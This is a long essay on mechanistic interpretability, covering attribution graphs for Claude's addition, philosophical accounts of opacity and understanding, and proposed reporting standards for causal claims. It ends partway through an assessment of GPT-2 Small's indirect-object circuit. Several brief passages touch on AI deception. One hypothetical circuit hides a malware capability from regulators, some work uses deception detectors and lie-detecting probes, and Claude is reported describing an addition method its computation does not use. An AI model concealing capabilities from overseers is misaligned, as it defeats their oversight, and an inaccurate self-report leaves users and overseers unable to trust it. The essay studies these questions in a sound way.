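If a method can't recover a ten-line program from a small transformer compiled from that program, researchers have good reason to distrust its results on a language model, where nobody can check them. Success is weaker evidence that the method works on language models, because compiled networks are unusually tidy and seldom make features share dimensions. In 2024, Rohan Gupta and colleagues tried to address this with InterpBench, a set of small transformers that they trained to follow known circuits, so that the weights look more like those of ordinary networks. But these networks, like the compiled ones, all contain the kind of circuit that the methods are designed to find, so a method could pass every test and still report a neat circuit in a language model that does the task with a collection of heuristics.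 Researchers could test for this error by including networks that have no neat circuit and checking whether the method reports one.

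## Judging whether a circuit explanation gives understanding

Whether a causal claim is true is a different question from whether it gives anyone understanding. If a language model does arithmetic with a large collection of separate rules, a correct account of it might run to thousands of entries. Each entry could pass every causal test, and someone who read them all might still be unable to predict the model's answer to a new question. A printout of the model's weights is the extreme case, since it is complete but explains almost nothing. Conversely, a simple account may be false but easy enough to follow that people feel they understand the model.

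Kästner and Crook mention a practical view of understanding, in which a person grasps an element of a system when she can use it to draw inferences, make decisions or carry out further tasks. Understanding is then partly an ability, which other people can check.

### One addition in Claude

Lindsey and colleagues' 2025 account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 is a good test case. They present it as an attribution graph, a diagram of a single run. To build it, the researchers replaced the model's MLP layers with a substitute trained to imitate them, whose 30 million features are easier to label than neurons. They kept the attention weights from the original run and added an error term wherever the substitute's output differed from the original layers' output. Each node is an active feature, an error term, or part of the input or output, and each arrow represents how much one node directly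 contributed to another. The researchers then dropped the least influential nodes and grouped similar features.

The resulting graph has separate routes for the size of the sum and its last digit. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens, but the graph contains no such steps.

Lindsey's group said that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In a companion paper on the method, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues reported that a substitute for a smaller model, run without error terms, predicted the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts.

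### Knowing the relevant elements

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the usual definition of opacity in 2009. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, suggests that an element is relevant if she can cite it to explain another element or the system's output. Anthropic's engineers can look up every weight in Claude, but the model is still opaque to them because no single weight explains why the answer was 95. The fact that the last-digit features were active explains part of it, at least to someone who knows what those features do.

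Read strictly, the definition is too demanding to be much use here because it requires knowledge of all the relevant elements. One important error term would keep Claude opaque, however much the rest of the graph explained. The definition also leaves open how a person gets from knowing the elements to understanding how they work together.

Humphreys suggested in 2004 that a process would become transparent if somebody could slow it down and examine each step. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that checking every step of a long program could take longer than a human lifetime, and that the checker might still not see how the steps combine to produce the result. Following one path through the program is not enough either, because the easiest path may be the one that immediately returns an error message, and following only that path would teach someone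 very little about the program.

This objection applies to the graph because it follows one path. A reader who understands how Claude added 36 and 59 may not know how it adds 136 and 259, or what it does when the same numbers appear in a question about train times.

### Algorithm, code and run

Creel divides transparency into the three kinds of knowledge that Rabiza borrows. Functional transparency is knowing the algorithm, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowing what happened in a particular run.

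Scientists can have any one of these without the others. Researchers on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, implemented the same model in two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that other cosmologists had missed, although the algorithm was well known. A balloon-borne telescope can have good code and still produce bad data, because cosmic rays can flip bits in its hardware. To find that fault, an engineer needs to know what happened during that particular run.

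| Kind of transparency | What the graph provides | What it leaves opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Two routes to the answer for this sum | Whether Claude uses the same routes for other sums |
| Structural | Which of the substitute's features contributed to which others | How Claude's own neurons do the work of those features, and why its attention heads looked where they did |
| Run | Which features were active on this prompt | Whatever the error terms stand for, and any effect of the hardware |

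The graph is weakest on structure. Its features belong to the substitute model, so a reader needs further evidence before treating a feature as part of Claude. Because the researchers held the attention weights fixed, the graph shows that information about the 9 reached the end of the prompt, but not why the attention heads moved it there.

More graphs would improve functional transparency if the same two routes kept appearing. But each graph explains only one sum, and nobody can draw one for every possible sum. To explain how Claude adds in general, a researcher eventually has to propose a rule, such as "Claude estimates the size and looks up the last digit", and test it on sums she hasn't traced.

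### Questions from different people

Zednik starts from the questions people ask about a system. He takes these from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system does and why, how it does it, and where in its physical parts this happens. Marr's example was a cash register. It adds prices because addition fits how people expect bills to work. It might add the last digits first and carry, using either metal wheels or electronic circuits.

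The graph for 36 and 59 mainly helps explain how Claude adds the two numbers. Claude and a cash register do the same thing for the same reason, but the graph suggests they use different methods. It shows only a little about where the computation happens, because its layers correspond to Claude's layers but its features don't correspond to Claude's neurons.

The explanation a person needs depends on their job. In Zednik's example of a system that assesses the risk of bank loans, a teller has to know what the input and output variables mean, while a software engineer has to identify and change the variables in between. Similarly, an accountant who wants to know whether Claude adds reliably would learn more from a test on ten thousand sums than from the graph. But a developer investigating why the last digit is sometimes wrong might find the graph very useful, since it gives her a short list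 of features to examine.

An auditor is harder to satisfy because she may want Claude's error rate and a reason to expect that rate to hold for unusual inputs. A graph of how Claude computes one ordinary sum gives her neither. Asking whether the graph makes Claude understandable is therefore misleading unless we say to whom and for what purpose.

### How it learned and what it learned

The philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes two dimensions of opacity in deep learning. How-opacity concerns how training changes the function a network computes. What-opacity concerns what the network has learned to exploit in the data. He argues that the two are independent because researchers can study each with methods that ignore the other.

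One of his examples comes from particle physics, where Spencer Chang and colleagues trained networks in 2018 to detect a hypothetical new particle in simulated data. They reweighted the data to remove the information carried by one physical quantity at a time, then checked how much worse the networks did. For one version of the particle, the networks could no longer detect it once information about mass was removed. For another version, they kept some of their ability until the researchers also removed information about the angles at which particles flew apart. The researchers learned which quantities the networks relied on without examining how training had changed the networks' weights.

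The graph for 36 and 59 does not reduce how-opacity. It describes a finished model, so it can't show why training produced a size estimate and a kind of addition table when carrying would also have worked. It does reduce what-opacity. Lindsey's group also found that the last-digit features were active on some texts that contained no written sum. In one, Claude was predicting the year in a journal citation, which it could work out by adding the volume number to the year the journal started. The model had evidently learned something more general than how to complete "36 + 59 =".

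These results were fairly easy to interpret because everyone already has the concepts of a last digit and a sum. Boge worries about networks that discover patterns for which scientists have no concept, for example if a network detected an unforeseen kind of particle. Researchers could then have a graph showing exactly which features were active but be unable to say what those features mean. Kästner and Crook expect researchers to invent the concepts they lack. They add that a mechanistic explanation should cover both what a network has learned and how its parts encode and process that information.

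### Explanations that are partly false

The graph describes some causes inaccurately. Claude contains no cross-layer substitute, its attention isn't fixed in advance, and the nodes the researchers dropped had small effects. The graph therefore couldn't give understanding if that required an explanation to be true in every detail.

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, argues that an explanatory model can give adequate understanding without matching the original model perfectly or computing a similar algorithm. He discusses methods like LIME, which explain a classifier's decisions through a simpler model. Critics object that the simpler model works quite differently from the classifier and sometimes gives different outputs, so its explanations are mere rationalisations. Fleisher replies that scientists learn a great deal from idealised models that are false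 in the same two ways.

Creel's discussion of LIME supports part of this. A medical system might weigh thousands of small factors in diagnosing flu, while LIME attributes the diagnosis to sneezing, a headache and the absence of tiredness. The system doesn't produce such a list when it makes the diagnosis, but the list might help a doctor notice a strange pattern, such as a system that counts toe injuries as evidence of short sight.

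But Claude's own account of the addition shows that Fleisher's defence needs a limit. The carrying procedure it describes is simple and gives the right answer to every sum, and the account is right that the last digit depends on the 6 and the 9. If an idealised explanation doesn't need an algorithm similar to the model's, this one might seem perfectly good. It would help someone who only wanted to know which digits matter, but not someone who wanted to know how Claude reaches the answer, because it gets the algorithm wrong.

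An idealisation can help if its distortions don't affect the answer to the question being asked. Fixing the attention weights may be harmless in an explanation of how Claude combines two digits that have already reached the same position, but it would ruin an explanation of how Claude finds the digits in a long paragraph. A researcher can check this by testing a prediction from the graph on the original model, where attention can change.

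### Evidence that connects a model to the world

Emily Sullivan, another philosopher of science, thinks opacity matters less than people assume. People can use Schelling's model to understand how mild preferences can lead to segregation without knowing which programming language it runs in, or even whether it runs on a computer or a checkerboard. In her view, the limit on understanding is link uncertainty, a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

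She compares networks that classify skin lesions with one meant to infer people's sexual orientation from photographs. Dermatologists already have good evidence that a lesion's appearance is related to cancer, so a skin-cancer network can help people understand the disease even if its inner workings are obscure. No comparable evidence links faces to sexual orientation, and the second network might have picked up differences in grooming or pose. Knowing its algorithm wouldn't by itself supply the missing evidence.

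Sullivan asks what people can learn about the world from a network. A circuit study is usually about the network itself, and in that case her argument gives no reason to ignore opacity, because the network's workings are the phenomenon being studied. Her idea is still useful for assessing the attribution graph, which is a model of Claude. The evidence connecting the graph to Claude limits how much anyone can learn about Claude from the graph. A clear graph with large error terms and no interventions on the original model would have high link uncertainty, however well its readers understood the diagram.

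If the researcher wants to learn about the world through the network, she needs evidence for both connections. In the addition example, the connection from Claude to arithmetic is trivial, since people can check the sum. A graph of a network that diagnoses skin cancer might accurately show that the network relies on a certain texture. A doctor would then understand the network better, but she would learn about cancer only with evidence that the texture is related to the disease.

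Fleisher describes link uncertainty somewhat differently, as not knowing which features of the world the network's components track. He adds that finding this out wouldn't remove all opacity, because the features might be so complicated that they look arbitrary to people. This resembles Boge's worry about missing concepts. Boge agrees with Sullivan that scientists don't need a full account of how training works, but he thinks that not knowing what a network has learned can stop them from using it to understand the world.

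### Can the explanation be short enough?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that large models have explanations that are both accurate and short enough to grasp. They regard these models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact through weak, non-linear connections. They think tracing a model's behaviour to neurons and circuits is a mistake, just as it would be for meteorologists to predict the weather by following each molecule, or for psychologists to explain a decision by adding up the contribution of every neuron.

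Their main argument is about compression. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, at least a billion times less. If such an explanation could capture what the model does, a far smaller model could presumably have done the same job. Much of a model's size goes into cases that no simple rule covers. A short explanation leaves out these cases, which are often the ones in which a model is dangerous.

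Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite earlier findings in the field. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, performs one task, and found a group of components that seemed responsible. When they changed the task's format slightly, those components accounted for less of the model's performance. In an earlier study of BERT, sentences that strongly activated a neuron seemed to share an obvious pattern, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers used different texts.

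The compression argument is convincing against a short explanation of everything a model does, but less convincing against explanations of single abilities. Most of the terabytes could hold vocabulary, facts and skills that have nothing to do with addition, and an account of addition can omit them. The length of an explanation also depends on what the reader already knows. Someone who knows trigonometry could rebuild most of the modular addition network's method from the phrase "it adds angles on a clock." It also isn't absurd that a much smaller program could replace that network, since such a program is easy to write.

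The argument about exceptions is harder to answer. An explanation can be correct for typical prompts and fail on unusual ones, as the Chinchilla study suggests. The graph for adding 36 and 59, for instance, doesn't show when Claude's addition goes wrong. Lindsey's figure of about a quarter of prompts also fits the view that many behaviours are hard to explain briefly, though it could equally reflect the limits of current tools.

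Williams and colleagues reply only to the charge that mechanistic interpretability is reductionist. They don't privilege any one level of description, so they think a researcher can give a mechanistic explanation without going down to the level of neurons. This seems right, and it weakens the contrast Hendrycks and Hiscott draw between mechanistic interpretability and their preferred alternative, representation engineering, which looks for concepts in patterns of activity across many neurons. If researchers show what such a pattern does and how it interacts with others, they have explained part of a mechanism at a higher level.

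But moving up a level doesn't answer the argument about exceptions, because a short description in terms of concepts can omit exceptions as easily as one in terms of circuits. Meteorologists can ignore individual molecules because the differences between them mostly average out. Whether the details average out in a language model is an empirical question, and the answer may vary between behaviours. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that models often keep working after researchers remove whole layers, which suggests that many details don't matter for ordinary behaviour. But a small detail might decide the outcome in the rare cases that most worry Hendrycks and Hiscott.

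### Testing for understanding

The BERT study shows that people can feel they understand a neuron when they have only seen a pattern in a few examples. Asking readers whether an explanation makes sense to them wouldn't detect this mistake, since a false explanation can also make sense. It would be better to test what readers can do with the explanation.

Suppose a researcher divides volunteers into three groups. The first studies the attribution graph for Claude's addition of 36 and 59, the second studies the explanation that Claude carries the one, and the third sees only examples of Claude's answers. She then asks everyone to predict what will happen in new situations and to rate their confidence.

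One question might be what Claude will answer if she suppresses the features that combine the 6 and the 9. According to the carrying story, this should also remove the 1 that Claude carries, so the answer should fall into the eighties. According to the graph, the size estimate comes from a separate route, so the answer should stay close to 95 but have an unreliable last digit. She can run the experiment and check the predictions against the result.

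Suppose that the first group gets 75 per cent of such questions right, the second 40 per cent and the third 42 per cent, and that the first two groups are equally confident. The people who read the carrying story feel that they understand how Claude adds, but they have gained no understanding of it. The researcher needs the third group to tell how much people could have worked out from the answers alone, and the second to tell whether any plausible story would have helped.

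If all the questions are about ordinary sums, every group will do well, because anyone who can add can predict that Claude will usually give the right answer. The test should cover interventions, sums written in unusual ways and sums that Claude gets wrong, and the researcher should choose the questions before she sees how the groups perform. She should include some that a reader can't answer by looking up an arrow in the diagram, such as how to make Claude answer 94. Someone who has understood the graph might suggest replacing the features for a 6 and a 9 with those for a 6 and an 8, while leaving the size estimate alone.

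A failure in this test could mean that the graph is false, or that it is true but its readers can't use it. To find out which, the researcher can have a computer calculate predictions from the graph. If the computer's predictions are accurate and the readers' are not, the result supports the causal claims, but the explanation needs to be clearer. If the readers correctly work out what the graph implies but Claude does something else, they have understood a graph that is wrong about Claude.

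## Standards proposed for causal claims and practitioners' responses

Suppose a researcher plans to claim in a paper that five attention heads supply the recipient's name in sentences like the one about John and Mary. She could use Hu and colleagues' principles and Joshi and colleagues' three rungs to decide how strong a claim her experiments support. Other recent proposals cover what she should report in the paper.

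Williams and colleagues make a general case for working with philosophers. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kola Ayonrinde, of the UK AI Security Institute, and Louis Jaburi define a mechanistic explanation. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they propose criteria for choosing between rival explanations. Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu borrow a norm from econometrics in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. Asiaee uses statistical methods in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026). In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), Orgad, Barez and colleagues ask how the results can be used.

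| Proposal | What she would have to add | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | What she means by words such as "feature", and what her division into heads is for | Her experiments |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition | Evidence that each step of her account matches a step inside the model | How she matches the two |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi's criteria | A comparison with rival accounts on simplicity, scope and other grounds | The weight she gives each criterion |
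| Lin and Liu | The assumptions behind the causal claim, and a test of at least one | The assumptions she didn't test |
| Asiaee | The range of prompts and interventions she means, and an interval around her score | Whether the score measures the mechanism |
| Orgad and colleagues | A decision someone could make with the result, and evidence that it helps | Whether the heads do what she thinks |

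### The case for philosophers

Williams and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers already rely on philosophical assumptions and would do better to examine them with philosophers. One of their examples is the word "feature". Researchers use it both for a pattern inside a network, such as a direction in its activity, and for what the pattern stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the pattern a vehicle and what it stands for its content. The claim that a model has a feature for the user's mood could mean that the model represents the user's mood or that a single direction carries this information. An experiment could support one of these claims and not the other.

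Williams and colleagues' most practical example is deception. On a standard definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause her to believe something false, and to lie is to state something one doesn't believe. A researcher who reports a "lying circuit" is therefore committed to the claim that the model has something like beliefs. Williams and colleagues also imagine three circuits that hide information. One hides from regulators that the model can write malware, another suppresses the home addresses of public figures, and the third withholds a diagnosis from a user with chest pain and directs him to emergency care. An interpretability method might flag all three as deceptive, but a developer should probably remove only the first.

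Williams and colleagues expect some readers to dismiss this as armchair theorising. They accept that criticism of some philosophical traditions, but not of philosophers who work closely with experiments. Levinstein and Herrmann, for instance, tested lie-detecting probes themselves, and Harding turned a philosophical account of representation into conditions that experiments can test.

Philosophers might also be redundant, either because researchers can do the philosophy themselves or because they already cite people like Judea Pearl and Daniel Dennett. Williams and colleagues agree that scientists such as Alan Turing can do good philosophy, but they think researchers borrow selectively and risk reinventing old ideas. They also concede that some philosophers know too little about machine learning, but reply that a growing number have technical training and that collaborators don't need identical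 expertise.

These replies show that philosophers can help, but not that the field needs them. Lin and Liu took their standard from econometrics, and Asiaee works in a biostatistics department, so researchers can evidently get careful thinking about causal evidence from several disciplines.

### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation in mechanistic interpretability to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation is about the network that turns a prompt into probabilities for the next token, not the larger system, which may choose tokens at random, search the web or call the model many times. An ontic explanation refers to things that exist in the model rather than to fictions that help people predict it. A causal-mechanistic explanation traces an unbroken chain of steps from cause to effect, and a falsifiable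 one makes predictions that could fail.

The claim about five heads would not meet this definition until the researcher explained how the heads produce the name from the prompt. The definition might exclude an explanation of why an AI agent booked the wrong flight, if the cause lay in the agent's tools or memory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this limit and describe the field's focus on models as a historical accident.

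Researchers usually call a circuit faithful if it reproduces the model's output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this behavioural faithfulness. They want explanatory faithfulness, which requires the intermediate steps of the explanation to match the model's activity at each layer. Suppose a program sums the numbers from 1 to 100 by adding them in turn. An explanation that uses the formula n(n+1)/2 is faithful only in the behavioural sense, because it gives the same answer but skips the running totals.

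This seems the right goal, but it is hard to measure. A verbal description has no activity to compare with the network's, so the researcher has to choose how to map its variables onto the network's. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that a perfect match means little if the researcher may choose any mapping.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that a model has one ideal explanation, which they call its ur-explanation, for researchers to uncover. Even if they are right, the exclusive-or networks suggest that a researcher may be unable to tell which of several accounts is the ur-explanation. People also might not be able to understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the field can succeed only if humans can understand most of what matters in a model's behaviour. They offer no argument for this, and invite others to prove or refute it.

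### Scoring circuits by their virtues

The companion paper starts with two groups whose explanations of the same model couldn't both be true. To choose between such explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect what they call explanatory virtues, properties they think make an explanation more likely to be true. They take these from Bayesian statistics, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, the physicist David Deutsch, and philosophers who explain events by general laws.

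Several of the virtues have formulas. Co-explanation measures how much better an explanation E predicts the observations together than one at a time:

co-explanation = log P(all observations | E) − sum of log P(each observation | E)

Suppose two heads both fail on a prompt, and an explanation gives each failure a probability of 0.5. If the failures are independent under the explanation, their joint probability is 0.25 and its co-explanation is 0. If the explanation instead includes a shared cause that makes the heads always fail together, the joint probability is 0.5 and its co-explanation is log₂(0.5 / 0.25), or 1 bit.

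They take from Deutsch the idea that a good explanation is hard to vary. They score an explanation by subtracting its complexity from the logarithm of its accuracy, and call the explanation hard to vary if no small change would improve the score. For instance, an exception that adds 10 bits of complexity is worth including only if it raises the log accuracy by more than 10 bits.

Circuit analysis does well on falsifiability and accuracy because researchers test circuits by intervening on them. Researchers may also require circuits to be complete and minimal, which encourages simplicity. A circuit is complete if it performs like the full model no matter which components researchers remove from both. It is minimal if each of its components makes a substantial difference to performance under at least one such removal. Researchers can't always find a circuit that meets both conditions and also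 matches the model's output.

Circuit explanations do badly on co-explanation, unification and lawfulness. Researchers usually explain one task at a time and don't prefer an account whose parts also explain a related task. They have few general principles about which circuits a network will contain. The heads that continue repeated sequences are a partial exception, since models seem to reuse them for many tasks.

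This verdict on circuits seems fair, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no general rule for weighing one virtue against another. Simplicity is a particularly risky guide to truth here. If a language model adds numbers with a large collection of heuristics, preferring simple accounts would lead researchers to the wrong one.

They are most hopeful about compact proofs, which use an explanation of a model to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. A good explanation lets a researcher prove a bound close to the real accuracy with little computation, whereas she might otherwise have to check every input. Nobody yet knows how to obtain informative guarantees for much larger models.

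### Disclosing assumptions

A causal quantity is identified if enough data would settle its value, given certain assumptions. An economist can't learn a training course's effect on wages just by comparing people who did and didn't take it. She also needs an assumption, such as that the two groups were otherwise alike. Economists routinely state such assumptions so that others can challenge them, and Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to do the same.

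Lin and Liu list three assumptions behind activation patching. The patched components must include every causal route to the behaviour, the patch must not open a route that is normally dormant, and the metric must capture the behaviour of interest. A high patching score doesn't establish any of these, as the dispute over dormant directions showed. Lin and Liu complain that researchers often report such a score instead of stating their assumptions.

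To document this, they deliberately chose ten papers from 2023 and 2024 on circuit discovery and patching, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. One person coded each paper and searched its main text.

| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a dedicated section state the identification assumptions? | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Do the researchers run a test that could falsify the claim? | 0 | 3 | 7 |
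| Do they use a score in place of assumptions? | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Eight of the ten abstracts only implied a causal claim, and the other two made one explicitly without giving its basis. The two papers that separated scores from assumptions were both critiques of existing methods, one by Makelov and colleagues.

Two people then independently coded 30 papers using only their titles, abstracts and publication details. Lin and Liu report that none of the 30 had a dedicated section on assumptions, but nobody can establish that from abstracts. The coders agreed only 57 per cent of the time on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions. Their kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu think the low agreement strengthens their case, because clear statements would have been easy to code. It could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear. Either 19 or 26 papers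 used a score in place of assumptions, depending on how the disagreements were resolved.

The smaller audit is therefore the better evidence, though it can't show how common the problem is. Lin and Liu also make mistakes in it, such as describing Bricken and colleagues' autoencoder study, which used a one-layer model, as work on GPT-2.

Their proposed rule has five parts.

1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim.
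2. If it does, name the strategy that supports the claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each one.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions change without it, or describe a result that would count against it.
5. Discuss what happens to the conclusions if the key assumptions fail.

Sparse autoencoders are one case where this could help. In 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues found that about a third of the features in a large autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. This is a serious problem for the assumption that autoencoders recover a model's one true set of features. According to Lin and Liu, the earlier papers had relied on that assumption without stating it, so readers had to work out for themselves which conclusions were in doubt.

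Lin and Liu recognise that authors might respond with boilerplate, and want reviewers to insist on substantive assumptions. Another weakness is that the rule doesn't apply to papers that avoid causal language. An author could replace "causes" with "is involved in" and leave readers with much the same impression.

### Certifying a score

Even if all her assumptions hold, the researcher has tested her five heads on only a sample of prompts. She may also check the results after 100 prompts, then after 500, and stop when they look good. An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval is valid only if she fixed the number of prompts in advance. Asiaee proposes a procedure that allows her to check the results repeatedly.

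1. She declares a population of prompts, a rule for choosing interventions, and a score between 0 and 1. Her target is the average score over everything she has declared.
2. She tests random cases and updates an interval after each one. The intervals have at least a 95 per cent chance of all containing the target, however often she looks.
3. She stops when the whole interval lies above a threshold such as 0.90, or when she runs out of budget.
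4. If she goes looking for failures, she weights the results to compensate. An intervention that she tests three times as often as her declared rule would counts for a third as much.
5. If she compares several candidates, she divides the permitted error among them. With 20 candidates, a 5 per cent chance of error becomes 0.25 per cent for each.

The freedom to keep looking makes the interval wider. With 2,000 cases, Asiaee's simplest formula gives an interval that extends about 0.03 either side of the average if the researcher fixed the number of cases beforehand, and about 0.07 if she didn't.

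Asiaee narrows the interval with a method based on betting. To rule out an average of 0.90, the researcher imagines a gambler who bets that the average is higher, on terms that would be fair if it were exactly 0.90. In a fair game, the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever multiplying her money by 20, so the researcher can reject 0.90 if the gambler does so. At the largest stake Asiaee allows, each perfect score increases the gambler's money by 5 per cent, so 62 perfect scores in a row would be enough.

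On sentences like the one about John and Mary, Asiaee certified that patching 13 heads in GPT-2 small recovers at least 90 per cent of the clean behaviour on average. This took 102 samples with the betting method and 1,875 with the simpler interval. But patching three heads alone passed the same threshold after 110 samples, so the certificate doesn't show which set of heads is the circuit. Asiaee says explicitly that the procedure addresses estimation, which is how precisely a sample measures a quantity, and does not address Lin and Liu's problem of identification.

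Declaring the interventions may be the more valuable part of the proposal. Asiaee compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a simplified version that kept half the units in one layer, using a test that swaps activity between images. The two networks agreed 99 per cent of the time when each unit had a one in ten chance of being swapped, but 69 per cent when the chance was one in two. An author who reported only the first figure, without the swapping rule, would make the simplified network look much more faithful than it is.

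### What practitioners say

Many practitioners agree that the field has a problem with evidence, though this doesn't commit them to a particular standard. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee Sharkey and colleagues, including Nanda, Casper and Geiger, divide reverse engineering into decomposing a network, describing what its parts do and validating the descriptions, and they discuss unsolved problems at every step. Williams and colleagues took their three examples from this paper and credit it with recognising that some of the field's questions are philosophical.

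In 2024, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe identified four uses of the word "mechanistic". The strictest requires a causal claim, while a looser one covers any study of a model's internals. The word can also refer to a particular community of researchers, or to interpretability research as a whole. If an author uses it only to indicate her community, it doesn't commit her to a causal claim, and a rule for causal claims may not apply to her. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition is one attempt to settle the meaning, but researchers can go on using the word in the other ways.

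In 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team was moving away from ambitious reverse engineering. The team now chooses problems it considers critical for making artificial general intelligence go well, and measures progress on proxy tasks that stand in for them. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda presents the change as a way to have more impact on safety with today's models. Google DeepMind also advises researchers to try simple methods first, such as prompting, probing and reading a model's written reasoning, and to design new ones only when these fail.

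This position is closer to indifference towards the proposed standards than to acceptance or rejection. A researcher who builds a deception detector can judge it by how many deceptions it catches, without claiming to have found the mechanism. That should reduce unsupported causal claims. But she may still need a causal claim if she expects the detector to work on future models, because its success on today's proxy task doesn't establish that it will.

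Others reject usefulness as the main test. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will matter, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples. This is a reasonable defence of exploratory research, but not of poorly supported claims about its findings.

Orgad and colleagues, who include Saphra and Wiegreffe, try to accommodate both sides. They call interpretability work actionable if it leads people to take actions that serve some other goal and that they wouldn't have taken otherwise. They rate it by how precisely it specifies the action and how well researchers have tested the action's benefits. They don't require this of every paper, and they credit early exploratory work on MLP layers with inspiring later methods for editing models. But they think the field rewards new methods too much and applications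 too little. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of submissions had at least one reviewer who found them insufficiently actionable.

Their checklist includes beating standard baselines such as prompting, showing that the effect generalises, and checking for damage to other abilities. These steps overlap with the controls a causal claim needs. Orgad and colleagues go further and argue that a successful application is evidence that a finding reflects the model's real behaviour. Model editing gives reason to doubt this. They list Meng and colleagues' method among their well-validated examples, yet its edits succeeded at nearly every layer, whether or not tracing had located the fact there. A method can also be useful without any claim about mechanism. In one of their examples, researchers estimated which demonstrations were harming a robot's training and achieved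 state-of-the-art results with 33 per cent of the original data.

### Whether practice has changed

The clearest case of philosophers influencing an experiment predates all these proposals. According to Williams and colleagues, Marks and Tegmark created new datasets for their study of truth partly in response to Levinstein and Herrmann's objections.

Criticism from inside the field may have improved work on patching. When Lin and Liu resolved their coders' disagreements in the authors' favour, two of the seven patching papers used a score in place of assumptions, compared with all six papers on sparse autoencoders. Lin and Liu partly credit research on patching illusions for the difference. But the samples are very small, and the patching papers may include the critiques themselves, as the smaller audit did.

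Researchers can also now compare methods more easily. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench and MIB, a 2025 benchmark that tests methods for finding circuits and causal variables. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on the pragmatic approach. The category is broad enough to include the philosopher David Chalmers, so the figure doesn't show how many people changed their methods.

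Lin and Liu's rule and Asiaee's procedure both date from 2026 and are probably too recent to have had a measurable effect. To measure any later effect, researchers could start from Lin and Liu's ten papers. They could collect papers from before and after the proposal that use the same methods, hide the dates, and have several people code the full texts for whether the authors state and test an assumption.

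*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) does much of what is recommended in the proposals. It studies an agent that uses a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to browse live websites. The agent received a list of possible actions for each page, but 32.6 per cent of the actions it chose weren't on the list. A probe could partly predict these errors before the model began to write. Steering along the probe's direction corrected 85 per cent of the errors and disrupted 7 per cent of the valid actions. At those rates, the share of valid actions would rise from about 67 to 90 per cent.

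Aghzal and colleagues went on to test the assumptions behind the usual methods. One is that a few components are responsible for the behaviour. Adjusting selected heads and MLP layers corrected at most 8.9 per cent of the errors, so they concluded that the computation is widely distributed. Another is that researchers can compare runs that differ in only one respect. When Aghzal and colleagues removed the valid action the agent had chosen, it made an invalid choice in only 38 per cent of cases, and the original and altered runs soon diverged completely.

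They describe their explanation as partial, and they cite Orgad and colleagues for the view that explaining a model includes being able to improve it. The citation is only modest evidence that the idea is spreading, because Mor Geva is an author of both papers. The study also gives a practical reason to care about mechanisms. The steering direction lost much of its effect after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions, and a developer who knew why the direction worked might have foreseen this.

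## A full assessment of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. Later researchers have re-examined the study many times, so there is enough evidence to judge its claims one by one. The model was already small and old, but Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call the indirect-object circuit the most studied circuit in any language model.

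Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. The model preferred the right name to the other one 99.3 per cent of the time, but gave it an average probability of only 49 per cent, because other words also received some probability. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent on the same task, presumably because of different scoring or prompts. Wang and colleagues' measure concerns why the model prefers Mary to John, not why it produces a name at all.

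### Tracing the circuit back from the answer

Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining name. They attributed these steps to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they grouped into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy the first "John" onto the next word, "went" |
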